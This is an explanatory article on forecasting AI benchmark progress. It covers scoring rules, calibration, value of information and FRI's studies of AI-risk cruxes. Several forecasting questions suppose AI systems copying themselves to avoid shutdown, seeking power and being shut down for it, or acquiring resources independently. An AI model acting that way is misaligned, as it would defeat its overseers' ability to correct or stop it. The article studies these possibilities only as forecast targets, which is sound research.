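# Human forecasts of AI benchmark progress and their use in strategic decisions

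## What a benchmark forecast is and how its accuracy is judged

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare results over time. A benchmark forecast is a prediction of those scores on a later date. For example, a forecaster might say that the best system will solve 40% of a set of mathematics problems by the end of next year, or that it has a 70% chance of solving more than 30%. People make these forecasts in online tournaments, on betting sites, in surveys of researchers and under contract to funders.

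Foundations that fund AI safety research, companies that build models and governments that regulate them all have to commit money and staff before they know what AI systems will be able to do when the work is finished. Benchmark forecasts could help with these decisions, but they have to be accurate far enough ahead and improve on simpler methods, such as extending a trend line. The benchmark score also has to track something that matters outside the test, and decision-makers have to act on the forecasts. Any of these conditions can fail even if the others hold. Accuracy has to be defined first, because a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right.

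### Benchmarks and the questions people ask about them

Benchmarks now exist for many kinds of mental work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, covers benchmarks for general reasoning (Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search), software (SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench) and mathematics (FrontierMath and MathArena), as well as separate test sets for tax, corporate finance and case law. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date, and most benchmark forecasts are about that figure. Others are about a milestone, a named achievement that a system either has or has not reached, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

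A forecast can't be judged properly if its question is loosely worded, however good the forecaster. Suppose someone asks how well AI will do by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A usable question specifies in advance whether a model counts if a company has announced its score but not released the model, whether the model may run code or search the web, and how many attempts it gets at each problem. It also specifies whether the result must be public by 31 December, or only the model, with testing to follow in January. It describes the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, because one model can score quite differently in two harnesses. It also names the source whose figure will count. Anyone can then resolve the question, which means using those rules to settle what the true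 answer was.

*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a question on the betting site Manifold, is a typical benchmark forecasting question. Its writers fixed the date, named the group AI Digest as the source, and specified that a score exactly on the boundary between two ranges counts towards the higher one. A separate section explains which AI systems count. The writers had to redraw the ranges from an earlier version because AI systems had already done better on FrontierMath than that version's writers expected, and they promised to create another market if scores seemed likely to pass 50%. This problem is common in the field, and a question with badly chosen ranges can lose most of its interest months before it closes.

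### Point estimates, probabilities and distributions

The simplest forecast is a point estimate, such as "the best FrontierMath score will be 40%." It is easy to read but hard to judge, because the forecaster hasn't said whether a score of 30% or 70% would be a surprise. A yes-or-no probability, such as "a 25% chance that the score passes 50%," shows the forecaster's uncertainty about one threshold. A full distribution shows it for every threshold, because the forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over all possible scores.

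On the Manifold market, traders assigned probabilities to ranges of scores. In one snapshot, they gave a 38% chance to a score of 65–100%, 21% to 50–65%, 15% to 45–50% and the remainder to lower scores, so their combined probability of a score of 50% or more was 59%. Other platforms let the forecaster draw a smooth curve. A reader can take a median and an 80% interval from either kind of forecast. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the true score is equally likely to fall above or below. The 80% interval is a range that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the true value, and it normally runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the distribution. The same tools work for questions about dates, where the forecaster spreads probability over the years in which a milestone might be reached.

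### Who makes the forecasts, and why the median usually helps

Metaculus is an open website where thousands of people publish probabilities on subjects from geopolitics to computer science. Hypermind is a commercial platform whose forecasters earn money for accuracy. In *AI Forecasting* (2023), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes commissioning Hypermind forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks on 30 June of four successive years. On a prediction market such as Manifold, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 38 cents, the price implies a probability of 38%.

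Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy on earlier questions, whatever the subject. The idea comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, six teams gave probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, months to a year ahead. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led and which drew on thousands of online volunteers. Each year the project took its most accurate volunteers and put them together in elite teams. Had they reached the top by luck, their results ought to have slid back towards the average in the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years running they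 did not slide back. (Good Judgment Inc. has registered the word as a trademark, as Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, had to add in a footnote, so some writers use other names for the same sort of person.)

Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whether or not they have a forecasting record. On AI questions they are mostly machine-learning researchers. They know which methods are under development, while superforecasters know more about how often confident predictions turn out wrong. It isn't obvious in advance which kind of knowledge should matter more, so some tournaments put the same questions to both groups.

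Organisers rarely use one person's forecast alone. They combine many, usually by taking the median, which is the middle forecast when all are put in order. Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes it as less noisy, less biased and quicker to update than most of the individuals who contribute to it.

The squared error of a group's mean forecast always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. The more they disagree, the more averaging improves on a member picked at random. If three people give an event probabilities of 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.187 on average. The mean and median forecasts are both 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. The median isn't guaranteed to improve on the average error in this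 way, but a stray answer can't move it far. If five people predict scores of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 95, the median is 40 and the mean is 49.

Some forecasting methods have beaten the plain median. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, attribute the Good Judgment Project's lead over the simple crowd average to training against common biases, work in teams and markets, the selection of superforecasters, and better formulas for combining answers. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that ordinary teams beat the crowd by about 10%, with superforecaster teams well ahead of both. Those margins come from geopolitical forecasts and may not carry over to AI.

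Combining forecasts also doesn't correct a mistake that everybody makes. If all five people have overlooked the same new training method, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and taking the median will remove none of that shared error.

### Calibration, sharpness and two scoring rules

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the answer to five of them turns out to be yes. Anna gives every question a 50% chance of yes. Ben gives five questions an 80% chance, and four of those turn out to be yes. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those turns out to be yes.

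Both are calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies: half of Anna's 50% events happened, as did four-fifths of Ben's 80% events and one-fifth of his 20% events. But Anna's forecasts give no indication of which events to expect. Ben's are sharper, meaning that his probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, say the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They also note that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so it can be measured as soon as the forecasts come in, whereas measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls forecasts that are sharp but not calibrated "not trustworthy".

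Forecasters need one number that reflects both properties, and the most common is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Anna is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.5² = 0.25. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

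The logarithmic score looks only at the probability q that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

As before, lower scores are better. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so its scores are negative and higher is better. The rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. Another forecaster, Carla, leans the same way as Ben on every question but says 99% where he says 80%, and 1% where he says 20%.

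| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: always 50% | yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben: 80% or 20% | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Carla: 99% or 1% | no | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Ben has the best score under both rules. Carla beats Anna on the Brier score but does much worse than her on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that Carla's two bad forecasts outweigh her eight good ones. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

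As in Carla's case, two sound scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that this can happen even with unlimited data. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize confident errors, and that depends on what the forecasts are for. Readers comparing headline accuracy figures therefore need to know which rule produced them. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open, another public tournament site, uses the Brier score.

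Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. This is easy to get wrong. Imagine a rule that simply awards the probability given to the correct outcome. Metaculus tests it on the roll of a fair die, where the honest probability of a six is about 17%. The honest forecaster earns 0.72 on average and someone who claims 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. For the Brier score a line of algebra excludes this. If an event has true probability t and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

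(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The first term is zero only when p = t, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so forecasters can't reduce it.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by choosing forecasts for their effect on the score. His score, described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, twice the modern scale. He scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19. It had rained three times out of ten, and a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42. Brier also noted that matching the observed frequencies of rain was not enough, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%.

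The term t(1 − t) is largest when an event is a toss-up, so even a flawless forecaster gets a poor score on such questions. Lu therefore cautions against directly comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions. A score of 0.15 on elections and 0.20 on AI does not show that people understand AI less well, because the AI questions may have been closer to toss-ups.

A fair comparison scores forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus publishes a "Peer score", which is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Forecasters should also have had the same information available. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, some people answered before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, and others answered afterwards, with much better evidence. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks all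 413 forecasters together, and also separately ranks the 138 who answered before o3 and the 275 who answered after it.

A question of the form "will an AI system do X before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes. If scoring stopped when the question resolved, a forecaster could improve their expected score by forecasting nearly 100% in the early years and lowering the forecast towards the end. Metaculus therefore averages each person's score over the question's whole planned life and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. A forecaster who was right early on can end up with a surprisingly small score, but has no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

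### Checking a whole distribution

When a forecast is a distribution, the basic check is to find the percentile at which the true value fell. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance to benchmark scores below 60%, and the score turns out to be 60%, the outcome fell at the 90th percentile. For a calibrated forecaster, a histogram of these percentiles over many questions is roughly flat, with about a tenth of the outcomes in each tenth of their distributions. About eight outcomes in ten then fall inside the forecaster's 80% intervals.

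Gneiting and colleagues give the usual interpretations of a histogram that isn't flat. A U-shape often means that the distributions were too narrow, since too many outcomes landed at the extremes. A hump in the middle means that they were too wide. A slope means that the forecasts were biased. In forecasts of AI progress, a concentration of outcomes at the upper end would mean that people had expected too little progress.

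A flat histogram is weaker evidence of forecast quality than it appears. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of weather forecasting. Their ideal forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere, while another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every day. Both had flat histograms, and both had 90% intervals that contained the outcome about 90% of the time, but the intervals averaged 3.29 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the other. A third forecaster assigned each day's forecast at random to one of three biased students, and its histogram also looked flat because the students' biases offset one another.

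So distributions need a score too. The logarithmic score carries over directly: take the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value in place of the probability. The common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It treats the distribution as a separate yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold ("will the score be at most 30%? at most 31%?") and adds up the Brier scores:

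CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a value of at most x, y is the true value, and the second term is 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the question. For a point estimate, it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 40% when the true value is 52% scores 12 points. It penalizes forecasters less than the logarithmic score does when the outcome is far outside their range, because it grows in proportion to the error, whereas the logarithmic score can become extremely large. Benchmark scores sometimes jump, so the choice of scoring rule can change which forecasters appear accurate.

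### Why a few dozen AI questions settle so little

All these checks need many resolved questions. With ten events at 70% each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time, and will look overconfident through bad luck. Ranking forecasters also takes many questions. Lu cites a simulation of a 50-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and one whose forecasts were made 6.5% worse by random noise. The noisy forecaster won 24% of the time.

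AI questions are scarce by this standard. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus reviewed every resolved question about AI on the site and found 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical or date answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. They simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject good calibration from the data. They were assessing their own employer's product, but this conclusion does not favor it. The 64 questions covered company finance, legislation and export bans as well as AI capabilities, so even fewer bear on benchmark forecasting.

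The simulation also treated the questions as independent, a deeper problem that collecting more questions of the same kind only partly solves. AI benchmark results are linked because one new method can raise scores on many benchmarks in the same month. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that when o3 arrived, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2.0% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for the model to repair, rose from 55.0% to 71.7%. Anyone who had failed to foresee o3 was wrong about both. The best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems with its own scale, rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, so benchmarks do not always move together.

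Correlation between events greatly affects how a forecaster's track record should be interpreted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of three events, and all three happen. If the events are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the forecaster was probably badly wrong. If all three depend on a single cause, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%, and the forecaster may just have been unlucky. The Brier scores are the same in both cases because they depend only on the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

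Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for the partial cases. When n outcomes share an average correlation r, the frequency with which they come true is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent outcomes. Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI questions. But with 64 questions, a correlation of just 0.1 brings the effective number down to about nine. Gneiting and colleagues make the same complaint about percentile histograms, where dependence between outcomes often gets in the way of formal tests. Metaculus makes a partial correction in its tournaments by changing the weight of questions that it judges to be highly correlated with others. That keeps one lucky guess from deciding a prize. It doesn't create new evidence.

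A person who happened to expect one breakthrough will look skilled on every benchmark it affected, and a single good year gives little evidence of whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky. Questions spread over many years, and over benchmarks that respond to different advances, test skill far better than the same number of questions resolved on December 31 of a single year.

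## When a forecast is worth having for a decision

An accurate forecast helps with a decision only if it could change what the decision-maker does. If a foundation would fund the same research whether next year's best FrontierMath score was 30% or 90%, even a perfect forecast of that score couldn't improve its grants. The value of information is how much having it improves a decision's outcome on average, so a forecast's value depends on the decision as well as the forecaster.

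The argument for using benchmark forecasts in strategic decisions has six premises:

1. The decision has a lead time: somebody must commit money or staff now and needs the results later.
2. The better choice depends on how fast AI capabilities advance in the meantime.
3. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores accurately that far ahead.
4. Their forecasts beat cheaper methods.
5. The benchmark score tracks what the decision-maker cares about.
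6. The decision-maker will act on the forecast.

Several common decisions plausibly meet the first two conditions. A funder may have to choose between a three-year study of weaknesses in today's models and work on methods for much stronger ones. If capabilities advance quickly, the study may be out of date before it is finished. Test designers need months to write and check a hard set of problems, so a team that starts when the best score reaches 90% will have no usable test during those months. A company whose next model might help people break into computer systems needs monitoring and access controls before the release. A government that wants its own staff to test such models has to recruit and train them well before it knows which skills the tests will require.

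Other decisions clearly don't need a forecast. A company that can reverse a choice within a week does better to wait for the actual score. It also doesn't need a forecast to justify fixing a security flaw that is worth fixing however fast AI progresses.

### A worked example

Suppose a company must decide today whether to build a safeguard against a dangerous capability that AI systems may have in 18 months. The safeguard costs 2 million and takes 18 months to build. If the capability arrives and the company has no safeguard, it loses 10 million. The safeguard would prevent that entire loss.

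If the capability has probability p, not preparing costs 10p million on average, so the company should prepare when 10p is more than 2, that is, when p is above 20%. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it prevents.

If capabilities of this kind arrive on time in 30% of cases, the company with no forecast prepares every time and pays 2 million, since doing nothing would cost 3 million on average. With perfect foresight, it would prepare only in the 30% of cases where it needed to, at an average cost of 0.6 million. Perfect foresight therefore saves 1.4 million on average, which is the most any forecaster can be worth to this company.

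The company now has four imperfect forecasters. Emil is calibrated and always says 30%. Dana is also calibrated, but she says 10% half the time and 50% the other half. Farah uses the same two numbers, but the capability arrives in 25% of the cases where she says 10% and 35% of those where she says 50%. Hugo says 5% when the true frequency is 10%, and 95% when it is 50%.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | True frequencies | Average cost (millions) | Saving against no forecast (millions) | Brier score |
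|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 30% | 30% | 2.00 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Dana | 10% or 50% | 10% or 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Farah | 10% or 50% | 25% or 35% | 2.25 | −0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hugo | 5% or 95% | 10% or 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

When Dana says 10%, the company does nothing and loses 1 million on average. When she says 50%, it prepares and pays 2 million. Its average cost is 1.5 million, so her forecasts save 0.5 million compared with always preparing. Emil's forecasts save nothing, because the company would prepare with or without them.

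Farah's forecasts leave the company worse off. When she says 10%, the company skips the safeguard and loses 2.5 million on average, while preparing would have cost 2 million. Had she said 25% and 35%, the company would have prepared both times and lost nothing by consulting her.

Although Hugo has the worst Brier score of the four, his forecasts save the company as much as Dana's. His errors are bigger than Farah's, but they never put a forecast on the wrong side of 20%. Vagueness and bias can both ruin a forecast, but only if they change what the company does, and modest errors do that only near the threshold. The direction of the bias also matters, because a needless safeguard wastes 2 million, while a missing one costs 8 million more than preparing would have. If forecasters tend to expect too little progress, they will tend to make the more expensive mistake.

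The same forecasts can be worth a lot to one company and nothing to another. If preparing cost 0.5 million, the threshold would be 5%, and the company would prepare whether Dana said 10% or 50%. If preparing cost 6 million, the threshold would be 60%, and the company would never prepare. Her forecasts would be worth nothing in either case, because they wouldn't change the decision. They are worth most, 1 million, when preparing costs 3 million. The threshold then equals the 30% base probability, so a company without a forecast would have no reason to prefer either option.

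Small changes to the example show how the other premises work.

Suppose Dana can't tell the cases apart until a year from now, when only a rushed version of the safeguard is possible. If the capability can't arrive before then, waiting for her forecast is worthwhile only if the rushed version costs less than 3 million. If it costs 2.5 million, waiting costs 1.75 million on average, slightly less than preparing today. If it costs 4 million, waiting costs 2.5 million on average, and the company should start now.

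Or suppose a free trend line already sorts the cases into calibrated forecasts of 15% and 45%. The trend line alone saves 0.25 million, so Dana would save the company only another 0.25 million, which is the most it should pay her.

Finally, suppose Dana always forecasts a benchmark score correctly. The best score has an even chance of passing 80%. The dangerous capability has a 50% chance of arriving if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Even this perfect forecast saves only 0.5 million of the possible 1.4 million. If the link between the test and the capability were weaker, with chances of, say, 35% and 25%, the forecast would save nothing, because the company would prepare whatever the score.

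### Choosing which questions to ask

In principle, a decision-maker should first find the probability at which the plan would change, then look for a question whose likely answers fall on both sides of it. But few people can write down their costs and losses as neatly as the invented company. Researchers have therefore instead measured how far the answer to a question would move someone's belief about a larger question, which can be done without knowing the costs.

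The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods and whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, also calls its measure "value of information", but it measures belief rather than money. A forecaster states the probability of a large, distant event U, the probability of a nearer event c, and the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c doesn't happen can be calculated from these three.

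One way to write the measure uses the logarithmic score. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a logarithmic score of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Learning whether c happened should lower that expected score, on average, by

H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U if c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U if not c))]

Dividing this by H(P(U)) gives the share of the person's uncertainty about U that the question would remove, from 0% for an irrelevant question to 100% for one whose answer reveals whether U will happen.

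In an example from FRI, a worried forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The expected logarithmic score falls from 0.562 to 0.533, so the question removes about 5% of the uncertainty. The reduction is small because a yes, which would cut the estimate by three-quarters, is unlikely, and a no would change the estimate only slightly.

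The arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1% or above. Their current estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by likelihood, and a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1%.

### What would change minds about AI risk

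In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. FRI published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The project had 22 participants, split evenly into a sceptical group and a concerned group. The groups disagreed over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

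The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and on video calls, and proposing "cruxes", which were near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's fall is weak evidence of persuasion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

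One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by several more years of progress without one. For the median pair of opponents, FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points only to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

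Most of the best questions were useful for only one group. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, the usual subject of benchmark forecasts, was a weak crux for both groups. One likely reason is that they barely disagreed about AI's long-run capabilities, but did disagree about the consequences. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

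This is a reason not to assume that a benchmark forecast will settle an argument about risk. Tests can still be useful evidence, since the crux about METR was a question about the result of a capability test. That test targeted the specific abilities that would make an AI hard to control, which a general mathematics or coding score measures only indirectly, if at all. FRI also suggested that forecasts of better benchmarks might make better cruxes than the ones its participants found.

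### Conditional trees

The participants in the collaboration had to invent their own questions while arguing about them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic method in *Conditional Trees*, another FRI study. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each intermediate event according to whether it happens, and ends each path with the probability of a distant outcome. Here the outcome was AI-caused human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000.

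The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named reasonably likely events that would shift that estimate considerably, usually at three successive dates. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most valuable questions. A separate team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with proper resolution rules.

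Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick judgments, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a smaller set of questions for a survey in which superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts answered a few questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 17%.

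The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that answering each question would remove. The researchers included three popular questions from forecasting sites for comparison.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
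| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (forecasting site) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| An AI reads and understands a novel (forecasting site) | 2030 | 0.05% | not asked |
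| A language model plays chess well (forecasting site) | 2030 | 0.00% | not asked |

Among the questions resolving by 2030, the one about people losing access to banking or voting ranked highest for both groups. If that happened, the experts' average estimate would rise from 17% to roughly 32%. If developers reached 2050 without having to shut down a power-seeking AI, the estimate would fall to about 10%.

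The superforecasters' high score for the 2030 question came mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. The question removed 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

McCaslin and colleagues report that, among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but so few people took part that this could have been chance. Differences between individual questions weren't statistically significant in either group.

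The screening was also poor at predicting what the experts would value. The researchers had included one question picked at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems independently buying over $1 million of goods or services a year. It came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The screening may well have thrown out better questions.

Still, the superforecasters rated the popular capability questions very poorly. McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasting sites don't specifically look for questions that bear on a larger one, and that people often forecast events simply because they find them interesting. They suggest that governments that mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight, at least when the concern is extinction.

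All these scores depend on which distant event is chosen. The answer to a question about a benchmark helps little in forecasting extinction in 2100, but it helps a great deal in forecasting whether a test designer will need a harder test next year. The scores also depend on whose beliefs are used. Experts gave the question about human-level machine intelligence thirty times the score that superforecasters did. A funder therefore has to decide whose beliefs and which decision the questions should inform before ranking them.

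A high score on this measure doesn't guarantee that an answer will be useful. Dana's forecasts in the earlier example remove about 17% of the uncertainty about whether the capability will arrive, more than any question in the table, but a company with a threshold of 5% would do the same thing without them.

The answers to several questions together can also be more informative than single questions suggest. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of answers to four of their top questions. If all four bad events happened, their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times. These judgments are hard to make, though, and there is little evidence that people accurately forecast what they would conclude from events that haven't happened. Many of the forecasters at first gave logically impossible sets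 of probabilities.

When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers will get their first real check on whether people change their minds as they said they would. FRI has also opened part of the exercise to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where people can forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator's outcome. The series is due to close in July 2100.

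### When a choice has no single threshold

Large strategic decisions, unlike the choice of whether to build one safeguard, rarely have a single probability at which the better option changes. A government drafting an AI law chooses among many provisions, doesn't know how much harm each would prevent, and has to satisfy people who disagree about what counts as harm. A laboratory that delays a model may change what its rivals do.

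A sceptic in FRI's adversarial collaboration similarly argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For anyone who agrees, the weeks of argument over which number was right had no bearing on what to do.

Many large decisions are made up of smaller ones. In a security budget, the first million might be worth spending if a dangerous capability has a 2% chance of arriving, and the tenth only if it has a 50% chance. Because each million has its own threshold, almost any change in the forecast changes the right amount to spend. A company can also commit in stages, for example by designing a safeguard when the chance reaches 10% and building it when the chance reaches 30%.

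This makes general accuracy more valuable than the single-threshold example suggests. Suppose many decisions depend on the same event, with equal losses at stake and thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For a decision with threshold t, preparing costs a fraction t of the loss, and everyone follows a forecaster who says p. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above p is unprepared and loses 1 − t more than necessary, which averages (1 − p)²/2 over all the thresholds. If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below p has wasted t, which averages p²/2. Either way, the average avoidable cost is half the squared error used in the Brier score.

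With 10 million at stake in each decision, Dana's forecasts would save an average of 0.2 million compared with Emil's. Hugo's would cost about 0.3 million more than Emil's, although they did very well for the company whose threshold was 20%. An organisation that doesn't know its thresholds, or publishes forecasts for many different users, has good reason to care about the Brier score.

Forecasters can predict the results of each option as well as the state of the world. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking experts and skilled forecasters which policies would most reduce a risk and what those policies would cost. They would then ask policymakers whether the answers helped, and use that feedback to write the next questions. A government comparing two laws needs estimates of what each would achieve, and a forecast of next year's coding scores can only be one input to those estimates.

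Forecasts work best for budgets, schedules and hiring plans, which people can divide into steps and revise. They are much less useful for one-time choices, such as whether to sign a treaty, and for choices where the forecast itself may change what competitors do. Accuracy alone won't get forecasts used in any of these cases. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision-making* treats the obstacles to using good forecasting methods in practical decisions as a neglected research subject.

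## Crowd forecasts commissioned by a funder and a researcher, 2019 to 2023

Two early efforts gave the first good evidence of whether crowds can predict AI benchmark scores. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. In 2021, it also paid for a Hypermind contest commissioned by Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. Both crowds underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not on everything they forecast. A year after the worst miss, Metaculus' forecasts of the same benchmarks were quite good, while Hypermind's were still poor on one of them.

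### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) announced a public tournament with $50,000 in prizes and about 30 questions in each of three rounds, covering the short, medium and long term. The five best forecasters across all three rounds would share $20,000, and another $6,500 would go to essays. The organisers hoped to learn how best to combine forecasts, and to use the results to draw a "highly accurate map of the future of AI".

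The final list had 111 questions, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. The questions covered the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks, how much computing a dollar would buy, how many papers on particular branches of AI would appear on a preprint server by a given date, and how much certain technology companies would be worth. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he found the percentile at which the true value fell in Metaculus' combined forecast when the question closed. He flipped the scale for measures where lower is better, so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than the crowd expected.

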